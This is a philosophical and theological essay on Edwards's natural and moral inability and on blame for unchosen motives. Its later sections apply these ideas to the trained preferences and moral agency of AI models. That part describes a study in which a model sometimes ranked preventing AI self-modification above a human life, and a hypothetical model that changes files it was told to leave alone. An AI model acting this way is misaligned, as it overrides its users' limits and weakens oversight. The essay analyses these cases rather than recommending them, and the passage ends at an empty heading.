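Atwater had this school in mind when he complained of theologians who limit sin to deliberate purposes and say that a person can reverse his purpose at any moment. He said that "moral inability" means nothing on their view, and that calling such a person unable is like calling a man unable to walk because he prefers to sit. He also said that a power to choose the opposite at the same moment in the same circumstances contradicts itself. This last objection is too hasty, since Taylor did not claim that anyone can make both choices at once. Atwater was more persuasive when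 he pointed out that people cannot reverse their loves and hatreds by deciding to. If those are sinful too, as Edwards and the Reformed confessions held, then being able to change one's purposes is not enough to obey God.

By this time ministers were using the same words for opposite doctrines. Jacob Janeway, a Presbyterian minister, had observed in 1818 that the distinction needed careful explanation. His *An Essay on the Inability of Sinners* described a cautious use, in which natural ability means only that people have the faculties that make them accountable. Taylor meant that they have all the power they need to repent. Two ministers could both say "You are able to repent" and disagree about whether it was true in any ordinary sense.

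### Hodge's reply

Charles Hodge (1797–1878), who taught theology at Princeton for more than fifty years, thought that preachers should give up the distinction in its popular form. He noted drily that Americans regarded it as one of their great improvements in theology. But he accepted much of the thinking behind it. He agreed that sinners keep their reason, will and conscience, that no creature can justly have a duty beyond its powers as a creature, and that this kind of limit differs importantly from an inability that comes from the fall.

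Hodge objected to the terms and their effect on listeners. He argued that "natural" and "moral" are not opposites, because the sinner's inability is both. It is natural in the way that selfishness and pride are, since it belongs to the present state of human nature, and it is moral because it concerns moral action and a moral change removes it. "Natural ability" is also ambiguous, as Janeway's and Taylor's uses of it show. Hodge thought most people would take it to mean full power, and in that sense the claim that sinners have it is false.

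Hodge worried most that the distinction between natural and moral ability would confuse or deceive people. If they hear that they both can and cannot repent, he argued, they will conclude that one of the statements is untrue, and they will have no patience with a technical sense that reconciles the two. He thought it no better to tell them that they can repent because they have the necessary faculties, since one might as well tell an uneducated man that he can appreciate the *Iliad* because he has all the faculties of a scholar.

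Hodge also disagreed with Amyraut about what holds sinners back. Amyraut thought that people who hear the gospel understand it well enough, but that desire keeps them from seeing its worth. Hodge thought that the blindness comes before the lack of desire. Someone who sees no beauty in a painting will have no inclination to look at it, and calling him disinclined explains nothing. In the same way, Hodge argued, sinners fail to love God because they do not perceive how lovely he is, and this innate blindness "lies below the will". Telling them that they need only be willing therefore misdescribes their trouble.

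The comparison fits experience, but it makes blame harder to explain. Nobody blames a man for being unmoved by a painting or unable to enjoy Homer, and on Hodge's account the unbeliever starts to resemble Amyraut's slow geometry student, who has an excuse. Hodge answered that the blindness comes from the corruption of the whole soul. Atwater, who took the same view of the mind, added that people do blame certain kinds of blindness. If a man watches someone torment a dog and sees nothing wrong, we think worse of him than of a man who sees that it is wrong but lacks the courage to interfere.

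On this view, a minister should tell people that they must repent and that they cannot do it by themselves. Atwater thought preachers should make their hearers feel their weakness, because only people who feel weak will ask God for help. He answered the complaint that this makes people idle by pointing to the saints, who believed that they could do nothing without grace and worked harder at holiness than anyone. But the saints were already converted, so their example does not show how the doctrine affects someone like Hopkins's listener, who has heard that he cannot repent and is looking for a reason not to try.

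## Where a bad inclination comes from and whether that matters

Someone Hopkins told to repent at once could admit that he had no love for God and still object that he did not make his own heart. Shedd's answer was that human beings freely acquired their bad inclination in Adam's fall, and he thought sinners would not be guilty otherwise. Edwards also believed that humanity fell in Adam, but in Part IV of *Freedom of the Will* he argued that a bad inclination is blameworthy because of what it is, however the person came to have it.

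### Blame that never lands

Edwards opens Part IV with *The Essence of the Virtue and Vice of Dispositions of the Heart*, in which he attacks the view that a bad choice or disposition is a person's fault only if it comes from an earlier fault of his. Suppose a man envies his brother. On this view he is to blame for the envy only if something else he did wrong produced it, such as years of brooding over his brother's success. Edwards argues:

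1. If the envy is the man's fault only because a faulty habit of brooding caused it, the brooding is his fault only if a still earlier fault caused that.
2. The same is true of the earlier fault, and of every fault before it.
3. If the series never ends, blame never lands anywhere, and nobody is ever at fault.
4. If the series ends in a first fault, no earlier fault caused that one, so it must be a fault because of what it is in itself.
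5. So the badness of at least one fault lies in its nature, which the view denied.

Edwards says that someone who locates all vice in its cause ends up claiming that "vice does not consist in vice, but in that which produces it". This regress resembles his argument that nobody can choose all their choices, but it doesn't depend on determinism, since a libertarian who thinks the first bad choice had no cause must still say what makes it bad.

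Edwards was answering John Taylor (1694–1761), an English minister whose attack on original sin was widely read in America. Taylor had written that necessary holiness "is no holiness", and that Adam had to choose to be righteous before he could be righteous. Edwards replied that Adam's first choice of righteousness could not then have been righteous, since no righteous choice came before it. In *Containing Answers to Objections*, a chapter of *Original Sin*, he also found an inconsistency between Taylor's claims that nothing is sinful unless it comes from our choice and that only the cause of a thing deserves blame, never the effect. Together, these claims imply that nothing is sinful, since only the effects of choice could be sinful and effects never deserve blame.

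Edwards thought that people made this mistake by generalising from outward actions. The movement of an arm is not good or bad in itself. Whether a shove is an assault or an attempt to save someone from a falling branch depends on the will behind it. People are therefore right to look behind the movement to the will, but then they look behind the will in the same way.

### Two ways to be the author of a choice

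It still seems unfair to blame a man for something he is not the author of. Edwards answers that "author" has two senses. A woman is the author of a letter because she decided to write it and the letter followed from her decision. She is the author of the decision only as its "immediate agent", the one who is deciding. Edwards says that, by common sense, blame for an outward action requires authorship by earlier choice, but blame for an act of will requires only immediate agency. Nobody could be the author of his first choice by an earlier choice, because there was no earlier choice.

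Edwards grants that whoever causes another person's wickedness may be to blame for causing it, but he counts the wickedness itself as a separate wrong. If a father teaches his son to despise foreigners, the father is guilty of the teaching and the son is still guilty of the contempt. Otherwise, Edwards says, the son's contempt would be no more a moral evil than an illness that someone had wickedly given him.

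An opponent might accept that consequence, at least for a young child. Poisoning a well is wicked although the sickness it causes is not, and corrupting a six-year-old might likewise be wrong without making the child guilty. Edwards has shown only that the father's guilt need not cancel the son's, which leaves open whether the son is guilty at all.

### Bledsoe's replies

In *Of the proposition that the essence of the virtue and vice*, Bledsoe agreed that the essence of virtue lies in its nature, because he thought this meant only that good acts are good and bad acts are bad, "whatever may have been their origin or cause". But he denied that we can therefore ignore origins. He said that a horse is a horse wherever it comes from, but that if someone told us horses drop out of the clouds, we would think he was describing phantoms. Bledsoe argued that anyone who says outside causes can produce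 virtue in us has likewise given it a false origin, and must be describing something else.

A banknote would have been a better example for Bledsoe than a horse, since an animal that fell from the sky and was exactly like other horses would arguably be a horse. A perfect forgery has the same paper and ink as a real note, but it is not money, because a banknote is partly defined by who issued it. If faults are like banknotes in this respect, the history of a motive can be part of what makes it a fault. The regress refutes the view that fault lies wholly in the cause, but it leaves open what the nature of a fault includes.

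Bledsoe also claimed, in *The attempt of Edwards to reconcile the scheme of necessity*, that no one has virtue or vice before he acts. Edwards believed that God created Adam already holy. Bledsoe answered that any delight Adam took in God when he was first created was God's work and earned Adam no more moral credit than the heavens earn for their glory. He held that virtue consists in using the will, not in feeling, since someone may weep over a poor man and give him nothing.

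This example shows that a feeling is not enough for virtue, but not that feelings have no moral worth. A man who visits his sick mother every day and feels only boredom lacks something he ought to have. Bledsoe also faced Edwards's question of what makes the first good act good, and replied that it "partook of the nature of virtue". He therefore agreed with Edwards that the series must stop at something good or bad in itself, but they disagreed about whether that is an act or a disposition.

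Bledsoe thought Edwards had contradicted himself. In *Original Sin*, Edwards argued that a choice is good only if it comes from a good disposition, so God must have given Adam one at the start. That seems to judge the choice by its cause, which *Freedom of the Will* forbids. But when a woman gives money out of kindness, she expresses her kindness in the gift as well as being moved by it. Edwards says in *Freedom of the Will* that a choice to love virtue is good only if some good inclination "was exercised and implied in it". A disposition can therefore be part of the nature of a choice as well as its cause, and the two books are consistent on this point. Bledsoe then raised a stronger objection, that if a good choice needs a good disposition, a bad choice should need a bad one, and Adam had none before he sinned.

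### Origin as one condition among several

Edwards argues against the view that virtue and vice lie "wholly in the origin or cause". A more cautious opponent could say that a motive is a person's fault only if it is bad in itself and he also came to have it in an acceptable way. If "acceptable" means that he acquired it through an earlier fault, the regress starts again. But the condition need not mention fault. It could require only that nobody implanted the motive with drugs or torture, or that the person grew up able to learn right from wrong. Neither condition requires an earlier fault, so the regress does not start. Similarly, a signature on a contract is binding only if nobody got it by threats or fraud, but it need not come from an earlier valid signature.

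Edwards could object more strongly if the condition were that the person had a real chance to become someone better. He would ask what made this person take one path and not the other, and would apply his arguments in Part II to the answer. An opponent who requires only a normal upbringing without interference also avoids that question.

Gary Watson's *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987) describes a real case in which origins seem to matter. Robert Harris murdered two sixteen-year-old boys in California in 1978 and afterwards ate what was left of their hamburgers. Readers are horrified by the murders, then learn that his father beat him savagely, his mother rejected him, and his sister remembered him as an affectionate little boy. Watson points out that this childhood makes us see Harris as a victim too, and wonder what we would have become in his place, though it does not make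 his cruelty any less cruel.

Edwards can explain much of this reaction. The parents did one wrong and Harris did another, and we can pity the child while blaming the man. Edwards has a harder time explaining why many people also think Harris deserved a lighter punishment. He treats hating a vice and punishing it as nearly the same thing, since he calls punishment "the expression of hatred". But punishment also takes away years of a person's life, or all of it. Someone could agree that Harris's cruelty was a vice, and truly his, and still think we may make him suffer for it only if he had a fair chance to become a better man.

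### Humanity's free act in Adam

Besides the nature of sin itself, most Reformed theologians relied on Augustine's answer that humanity lost, through its own free act, the power to will what is good. In their usage, the doctrine of original sin has two parts, which Edwards distinguishes in a passage that opens *Jonathan Edwards' Doctrine of Original Sin* (2010). One is the depravity with which everyone is born, and the other is the imputation of Adam's first sin, meaning that God counts it against Adam's descendants and holds them liable to its punishment.

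Reformed theologians had two main explanations of how Adam's sin could count against everybody. Some, such as Shedd, held that the whole race was really present in Adam and acted in him. Others held that God made a covenant with Adam as the representative of his descendants, so his act bound them much as an ambassador's signature binds a country. The Westminster Larger Catechism calls Adam a "public person" for this reason.

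Representation explains why people bear the results of an act better than it explains why they are to blame for it. Citizens may have to repay money that their government borrowed before they were born, but nobody thinks them guilty of borrowing it. Bledsoe's *The imputation of sin not consistent with human* quotes Bishop Burnet, to whom it seems unjust "to reckon men guilty of sin which they never committed". That complaint would fail if everyone really acted in Adam, but it is hard to say what anyone else contributed to his decision, or why they would share in his first sin and none of his later ones.

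Both explanations also assume that Adam was free in a way that his descendants are not. Turretin could say that Adam was free from slavery to sin before the fall, and a theologian who accepts Muller's reading could add that Adam had a real alternative when he ate the fruit.

### Edwards on the root and the branches

Edwards wrote *Original Sin* largely against Taylor, who argued that if people are born corrupt, the God who makes them must have made their corruption. In *God not the Author of Sin*, Edwards replies that human nature can become corrupt without anything being added to it. God gave Adam two kinds of principle. The lower kind, such as self-love and natural appetite, belongs to human nature. The higher kind, love for God, depends on the presence of God's Spirit. When Adam sinned, God withdrew and the higher principles ceased, as "light ceases in a room when the candle is withdrawn".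 Self-love had been useful while it served the love of God, but it became ruinous once nothing governed it. Adam's descendants begin life without the higher principles, so they put themselves before God. Edwards denies that this makes God the author of sin, since God only withholds an influence and puts no evil into anyone.

Taylor accepted that a man who has made himself wicked by his own acts stays wicked in the ordinary course of nature, and that the course of nature is nothing apart from God's action. Edwards argued from these claims that if God can keep a bad habit going without being its author, he can also let children be born without holiness. In the next chapter, Edwards took up the objection that the man started his own bad habit and the child did not.

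That chapter, *The Imputation of Adam's Sin stated*, answers the objection that Adam and his descendants are different people. Edwards asks what makes anything the same over time. A hundred-year-old tree may not share a single atom with the sprout it grew from. He argues that the moon's existence a moment ago cannot cause its existence now, because that moment has passed and a cause cannot act when it doesn't exist. God must therefore produce the moon afresh at every moment, just as new rays of sunlight constantly renew its brightness. In his view, what we call one lasting thing is a series of new effects that God treats as one and gives the same properties.

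According to Edwards, a man remains guilty of a crime he committed forty years ago only because God has established a unity between the man then and the man now. Edwards concludes that God can also establish a unity between Adam and his descendants, as between a root and its branches. Treating them as one is not false, because in such matters "a divine constitution is what makes truth".

In *Is Imputation Unjust?*, Storms says that nobody has answered that question with "more creativity and depth". Edwards's answer is ingenious, but it seems to allow too much. If only God's arrangement connects a man with his own past, God could make a stranger guilty of the man's crimes by arranging things differently. Edwards replies that God's wisdom governs what he establishes, and that the unity of Adam's race fits a world in which every plant takes its qualities from its parent. But a man who robbed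 a shop at twenty remembers planning it, and perhaps still has the money. Edwards himself counts continuing consciousness as essential to being the same person, and nobody remembers eating the forbidden fruit. He would say that memory, too, continues only because God sustains it. That may be so, but God has still given the robber a tie to his crime that Adam's descendants do not have to Adam's sin.

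Edwards based the charge of guilt on more than God's arrangement. He thought everyone is born with a disposition that fully consents to Adam's rebellion. This disposition comes before the charge, so Adam's sin is "truly and properly theirs" before God imputes it to them. Edwards used the same idea to explain Ezekiel's statement that a son will not suffer for his father's wickedness, because the son in that passage has seen what his father did and rejected it.

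This view agrees with Edwards's claim that vice lies in the nature of a disposition, but it gives Adam a smaller part in explaining blame. If a bad disposition is blameworthy in itself, a person born with one would be to blame even without Adam. The union with Adam explains why everyone has this disposition, and it is meant to show that God is just in withholding the influence that would prevent it.

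Edwards also argued that the arrangement was kind. Adam was a grown man when his trial began, and he had the welfare of the whole race to think about, so he was more likely to obey than each of his descendants would have been if tried alone from childhood. Even if that is right, giving humanity good odds does not make Adam's descendants guilty of his sin, just as a child is not guilty when a guardian stakes the child's inheritance on good odds and loses.

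### Adam's first sin

In *The Will*, Storms, who usually defends Edwards, calls the fall of Adam "the most problematic element in Edwards's theology of the will". Edwards held that the prevailing motive determines every choice, and that God created Adam with good inclinations and no sinful ones, so it is hard to see what could have given Adam a prevailing motive to disobey. God's withdrawal cannot explain the first sin, because God withdrew as a punishment for that sin.

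In *Freedom of the Will*, Edwards gave the problem only a short section, *Concerning sin's first Entrance into the world*. He says that sin arose from the imperfection that belongs to any creature, and that an evil act came first and introduced the lasting habit. He spends most of the section arguing that the Arminians are no better off. If a sinful choice determined the first sinful choice, there was a sin before the first sin, which is like saying that "a child begat his father". If the first sinful choice was an accident, Adam was not to blame for it. Like the regress in Part II, these replies are much weaker against Reid's view that people simply make their choices. Adam's lack of a sinful motive is also a smaller problem for Reid than for Edwards, who thought that a motive determines every choice.

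In *Jonathan Edwards' Account of Adam's First Sin*, John Kearney finds a fuller answer in Edwards's notebooks. On his reading, Edwards thought that God gave Adam "sufficient" grace, which inclined him to obey and kept his appetites under the control of his reason, but not "efficacious" grace, which would have made him certain to resist every temptation. The serpent claimed to have learned to speak by eating the fruit, so Eve concluded that the fruit could make her and Adam like gods. Adam also came to think that eating it would be best for himself, although he knew that it was wrong. His appetite overcame his love of duty, which it could not have done without this mistake.

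Clyde Holbrook, who edited *Original Sin*, asked how the delusion could have taken hold of Adam unless it appealed to a sinful tendency he already had. Kearney answers that a natural appetite and a false belief are enough to produce one bad inclination, and that a single act does not require a settled disposition. John Gerstner objected that a grace that does not keep someone from falling is not sufficient. Kearney replies that people do not always act on their inclinations. For example, a man inclined to laugh at jokes may not laugh when he is in a sour mood.

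Kearney makes it easier to imagine how a good person could do wrong, but the sour mood is itself a cause. On Edwards's principles, the grace Adam had, the serpent's story and the fruit in front of him together made it certain that he would eat. So Adam's sin, like everyone else's, happened by moral necessity. If he was to blame for it, it must be because he knowingly preferred himself to God, not because he could have gone either way. Edwards can accept this because he thinks blame depends on the nature of the choice. A theologian who blames sinners because humanity once had an open choice cannot also accept Edwards's account of how Adam chose.

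### Unchosen sin and implanted motives

In *Stricken by Sin, Cured by Christ* (2013), a study of Augustine, the theologian Jesse Couenhoven argues that people can be culpable for wrong beliefs and loves that they neither chose nor could have avoided, because these belong to them as people who judge and care about things. This is close to Edwards's view that being the immediate agent is enough to count as the author, and it has some support in ordinary life. A man who grew up despising his neighbours' religion never decided to despise it, yet they can reasonably resent his contempt and expect an apology. As with Harris, it is less clear that such contempt would justify severe punishment.

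Fischer and Ravizza are more concerned with how people acquire their motives. Their test requires that the process behind a person's choices be his own, and they say it becomes his own when he takes responsibility for it. He must see that his choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame him for them, and base this view of himself on good evidence. Children usually learn to see themselves this way when their parents scold and thank them. This requirement makes a person's history matter without starting Edwards's regress, because a child does not have to be to blame for learning to see himself this way.

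On this account an adult can be to blame for acting on spite even if he was born with a spiteful temper, as long as he has grown up in the usual way. It implies that a newborn cannot be to blame for anything, whereas Edwards thought that people are guilty from the first moment of their existence. Fischer and Ravizza accept the awkward result that someone who sincerely never came to think of himself as a fair target for blame would not be responsible for what he does.

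Alfred Mele's *Manipulated Agents* (2019) presents a harder case for Edwards. Sally is one of the kindest people alive. While she sleeps, brainwashers replace her values with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing and who worked to silence his own conscience. Sally wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, sees no reason not to, and kills him. Her motives are as bad as Chuck's, but most people would blame Chuck and excuse her. If they are right, a bad motive is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Frankfurt's requirement that she endorse her desire does not separate her from Chuck either, because the brainwashers also made her endorse it.

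An Edwardsian could say that the brainwashers destroyed Sally and made a different person, the killer. But he should be careful about saying that a motive produced by a sudden change from outside is never a person's own. Reformed theologians believe that God gives converts a new heart they did not choose, and that the love they then feel is truly theirs. Because Edwards gave God all the praise for this change, Bledsoe concluded that the new love could not be the convert's virtue. Edwards could reply that God deserves the praise for producing the love, but that the love is still good in the person who has it. By the same reasoning, Sally's malice is still bad in her, although the brainwashers are to blame for producing it.

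In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele describes a case with no earlier self. A goddess called Diana, who knows the laws and present state of her deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She puts together a fertilised egg, atom by atom, that will grow into a man called Ernie. Ernie grows up normally, thinks clearly and controls himself well, and thirty years later he decides, for his own reasons, to do exactly what she planned. Mele argues that Ernie is not responsible for the act, that he does not differ in any important way from anyone else in a deterministic universe, and that therefore nobody in such a universe is responsible. An Edwardsian has to reject the first step, since he believes that God knew and settled what every person would do before making any of them. He can say that if Ernie's act was cruel, Ernie was cruel in doing it, and that any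 wrong Diana did in planning it is a separate one. He can also excuse Sally without excusing Ernie, because Diana did not replace anyone's values and Ernie has never had any other character. People who feel sure that Ernie is innocent will not find this persuasive, but they can't use the regress against the Edwardsian, because Ernie's cruelty doesn't need an earlier fault to make it bad.

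## Whether an AI model acting from trained preferences meets Edwards's test

Companies that make AI models do something a little like what the imaginary goddess does when she builds Ernie to carry out her plan. A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment, or token, at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing, then train it further to favour some kinds of answer over others. Trained preferences are the stable tendencies that result. If a model with a bad preference does harm, one person may say that it acted on its own motives and another that its training made the act certain. Edwards thought a human being could act on his own motives even when earlier causes made the act certain, and that this certainty did not excuse him.

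Theologians have begun to write about AI and moral agency, but none seems to have used Edwards's distinction, so the application below is original. The closest Reformed work is Xu's *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), which uses the old Reformed pair of archetype (an original pattern) and ectype (a copy of it). Xu concludes that machines have a "partial" moral agency that extends human agency. Xu draws on the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who says that computer systems contain their designers' intentions but have no "intendings to act" of their own.

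Other Christian writers vary in how cautiously they judge AI. *AI, Agency, and the Human Will*, published by the ELCA, a Lutheran church in the United States, grants that current AI systems are agents of a kind. It starts from Luther's view that a picture of what is good steers the power to choose, and argues that machines can pursue only goals that someone can specify as concrete outcomes. *Image and Artifact*, a Christian statement on AI, says that machines "cannot sin or obey, merit or bear guilt". TaxProf Blog quotes a similar view, based on the Dutch Reformed theologian Herman Bavinck, that AI has no soul and no responsibility before God.

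These writers mostly begin with what a machine is. Edwards's definitions suggest four questions about what it does and why:

1. Does the model choose according to something that works as a preference?
2. Does its action follow from that preference or from an outside obstacle?
3. Would it do otherwise if the preference were different?
4. Does it have what Edwards requires of a moral agent?

The first three conditions concern the kind of necessity under which a model acts, but blame also depends on the fourth. A thermostat nearly passes the first three, yet nobody blames it when a room is too warm. It "favours" 20 degrees, heats the room unless the boiler is broken, and would behave differently at another setting.

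### How stable trained preferences are

Edwards said that a motive's tendency to move the will exists before the person chooses, but he could infer its strength only from the choice. Researchers can give a model the same choice thousands of times and see whether the tendency holds.

Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine models that anyone can download and run generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers settled quickly under repetition, and the results held up when the researchers reworded the prompts, reordered the options or changed how much randomness went into the output. Different models disagreed widely, even about the most probable answers, which is what one would expect if the preferences came from training. But developers use such models to stand in for human customers,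 so a stable answer may only reflect a stable picture of other people's tastes rather than the model's own preferences.

Other choices are less steady. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models on choices between the short and the long term. For horizons of between one and five years, several families of models often changed their answers when the researchers swapped only the order of the options. Such a model tends to pick by position rather than from a preference for what the option offers. Across eight ways of framing the choice, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed.

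In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's choices depend on the task it is doing. They gave five models pairs of options, either as a bare question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on matters such as which has "better vibes" and which has the higher life expectancy. The task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons. For one model, the researchers also found that rewording the question made a significant difference in 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the randomness did so in 5 per cent.

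In the second experiment the models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. Rankings from different jobs had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical, but on average 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the jobs. The researchers also calculated rates of exchange, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across jobs was about two and a half times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it wrote school essays, but it did so for no region when it wrote news articles, Reddit posts or answers to bare questions.

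These shifts do not by themselves take a model outside moral necessity. Edwards thought that the motives in view at the moment determine a choice, so a generous woman may walk past a collecting tin when she is late for a train. But a school essay gives a model no comparable reason to value a life less. Perhaps the models were only writing what they predicted such an essay would contain. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from a real change of preference.

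Developers hope for more settled preferences. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution, a long account of the character it tries to train. The company says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to laying down strict rules, and hopes the model will hold these values as its own. To the worry that values from training cannot be the model's own, it replies that everyone's character comes from somewhere. Edwards would have liked this reply, since he thought a person free if he could act on his choice, whatever had caused that choice. But Anthropic's hopes are not evidence that training produced such a character. Trhlik and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests, the preferences of Claude Mythos Preview shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though the tests covered only one narrow scenario.

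Current models have something that works as a preference in large matters, such as choosing to save a life over receiving money. When the options are close, they often have only a leaning that depends on the task. Edwards's habitual inability requires a fixed inclination, so it fits the large matters better.

### Obstacles and unwillingness

A model may fail to do what its user wants for several reasons. For each one, the middle column below shows whether the failure would remain if the preference changed, which is Edwards's question.

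| Model | Would a different preference change the result? | What the inability resembles |
|---|---|---|
| A small model asked to prove a hard theorem, which lacks the skill | No. It fails however strongly its training favours a correct proof | Natural, from the understanding |
| A model whose finished answer a separate filter deletes | No. The model produced the answer and the filter stopped it | Natural, from an outside obstacle |
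| A model asked for today's train times, with no means of looking them up | No. The facts never reach it | Natural, from the understanding |
| A model that could write a cruel poem about a private person, but refuses because of its training | Yes. It has the skill and the information | Moral, habitual |
| A model that changes files its user told it to leave alone, though it could have kept to the others | Yes. It had a way of staying within its limits | Moral, like the drunkard's inability to leave the liquor alone |

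The inability the filter causes is still natural, even if the filter belongs to the same product as the model. In *Of the distinction of natural and moral Necessity, and Inability*, Edwards looks for an obstacle "extrinsic to the Will", and he counts defects of a person's own body as such obstacles. Treating the model and the filter as one agent, with the filter as its conscience, does not fit well, because the filter acts only after the model has chosen.

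The case of the missing timetable is less clear. Edwards's first definition counts "the want of sufficient motives in view" as moral inability, and a model without the timetable has nothing in view to favour the right answer. His later test is whether the motive could have reached the mind, and by that test the inability is natural. If the model has a search tool but its training leads it to guess, its inability is more like the moral inability of the man who burns his benefactor's letter unopened.

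Chatbots often refuse requests with the words "I can't help with that", and Edwards would have objected to "can't". He thought it improper to say that a malicious man "cannot hold his hand from striking", because the hand would obey him if he chose to hold it back. By the same standard, a chatbot that refuses to write a cruel poem can write it, and only a contrary preference prevents it. This inability is moral, like a loving child's inability to be willing to kill his father, so moral inability in a model is not in itself a defect.

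The last row assumes that the model had registered which files were off limits, which may be hard to tell in practice. Suppose a developer finds in testing that a model sometimes stays within its authorised scope and sometimes exceeds it. The model probably has the skill to stay within its limits, but the failures could still reflect either natural or moral inability. If it misreads the limits, the inability resembles a defect of understanding. If it represents them correctly and crosses them because its training favours finishing the task, the inability resembles the drunkard's. The developer could help settle which it is by stating the limits more plainly and checking whether the model then keeps to them.

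The third question is easier to test with a model than with a person. Nobody can remove a drunkard's thirst to see what he would do without it, but developers can train a model further and give it the same task again. Trhlik and colleagues found that the same network ranked the same outcomes differently when only the job changed, so it could produce either ranking without retraining. Retraining, however, can add skill as well as change preferences, so a model that succeeds afterwards may have been naturally unable to do the task before.

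Chance also affects what a model does. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually samples one at random, giving more probable tokens a better chance. Moral necessity is a sure connection between motive and choice, but here the output depends partly on a random number that has nothing to do with any preference. If a model refuses a request in 999 runs out of 1,000, chance affects little more than the wording, and the refusal is very close to morally necessary. If it refuses in 500, chance determines whether it refuses in a given run.

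Edwards considers a similar case in Part II of *Freedom of the Will*. He imagines that he has decided to touch one of the squares on a chessboard but has no preference among them, so he lets an accident, such as where his eye happens to fall, settle which one he touches. He has a motive for touching a square but none for touching that particular one. The model that refuses in 999 runs is in much the same position with its wording.

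### Whether a model can be a moral agent

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, argues that language models could meet a compatibilist standard based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this standard an agent must weigh its options against its values, keep its decisions in line with those values, and revise them when new reasons appear. It need not be conscious or have an undetermined will. Porter gave models moral dilemmas with the randomness set to zero, so that the model and the prompt fixed each answer. Porter varied the circumstances by adding a personal relationship or social pressure, and prompted the models to look back at their earlier decisions. The hypothesis would have failed if the answers had never changed. Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices to new information and to inconsistencies that came to light, and concludes that they have free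 will to some degree.

The design suits the question because it looks for responses to reasons in a system whose outputs are determined by earlier causes. But a changed answer is weak evidence of a response to reasons, since things that don't respond to reasons, such as weathercocks, also change. Fischer and Ravizza's test requires an understandable pattern, so a model should change its answer when a good reason appears and keep it when only something irrelevant has changed. Trhlik and colleagues found many cases where irrelevant changes altered models' answers. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but greater ability may not fix this, since the smallest of their five models was the steadiest and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted the most. Porter also claims that models can feel psychological discomfort at their own inconsistencies, but the models' answers cannot establish this.

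IACE's *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* takes the opposite view, partly because an AI system's outputs are determined in advance. Even the random numbers it uses come from a formula. Edwards's followers cannot use this argument, because on their view human choices are just as certain in advance. They could use the paper's other argument, that a system that only performs calculations has no awareness of what it is doing.

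The fullest recent argument against responsibility is by Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for a leading conference on machine learning. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To do that, it needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
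3. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot take their outputs as their own.
4. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet compares a model to a thermometer that reads 22 degrees. The reading means something to the person who looks at it but nothing to the thermometer, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. A model can argue in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another that they may break them, with no means of reconciling the two or treating either as binding. Keshet thinks the argument also applies to models that write out chains of reasoning, because they still select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an outside score. Keshet writes of sampling that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

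Edwards gave nobody credit or blame for accidents, so he would have agreed about randomness. But the argument depends less on sampling than the paper's title suggests. Porter's models ran without sampling, and Keshet would still deny that they chose anything, so the argument depends mainly on its third step.

Keshet supports that step partly by describing training as the prediction of the next token, with no sampling involved, but that describes only the first stage. Developers commonly go on to use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those that score well more likely. A model trained this way does more than echo the statistics of human writing, but this does not show that it commits itself to anything. ELCA mentions a cleaning robot that was trained to move as fast as it could without bumping into objects. It learned to drive backwards, because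 its collision sensors were all at the front. Nobody would say that this trained preference committed the robot to anything.

The example of the promises is more persuasive. People contradict themselves too, but when a friend points out that a woman has defended both keeping and breaking promises, she can decide which view to hold from then on. A model can write a retraction, but the retraction does not usually carry over to its next conversation with someone else.

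Edwards requires less than Keshet in one respect, because he holds that a person is the author of a choice simply by making it. But he also says in *Freedom of the Will* that a thing without a will can have neither liberty nor its opposite. If a model has no will, a filter no more takes away its liberty than a dam takes away a river's. Natural and moral inability would then apply to models only by analogy, and the table could be used to classify the causes of their failures but not to find them at fault.

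Edwards's conditions for moral agency include a sense of good and evil, a sense of desert, and the ability to respond to moral motives. Models come closer to meeting these conditions than the animals he excluded, because moral arguments change their answers and they can explain what someone deserves and why. None of these experiments tested whether a sense of desert lies behind those explanations.

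Edwards would almost certainly have said that an AI model does not meet his test. He used "a clock or mere machine" as his example of something that can earn no reward, and he said that the power of willing belongs to "the man, or the soul". He also identified the faculties needed for moral agency with the natural image of God, which survived the fall, unlike the moral goodness that Adam lost. Anyone who accepted this and thought that a machine had those faculties would have to say that it bore God's natural image. *Image and Artifact* denies that any artifact does, whatever its intelligence or use of language. A secular follower of Edwards could keep his conditions for moral agency without tying them to God's image, and would then have to judge a machine by its faculties.

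A model whose training reliably leads it to overstep its limits therefore resembles an agent acting from moral necessity, but this is not enough to make it blameworthy. Edwards's argument that moral inability is no excuse applies only to agents who can be blamed at all. Even a model that met all his conditions would raise the same doubts as Mele's Ernie, whom someone else designed. If a developer retrained that model to be cruel, the case would be closer to that of Sally, who was brainwashed.

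### What developers answer for

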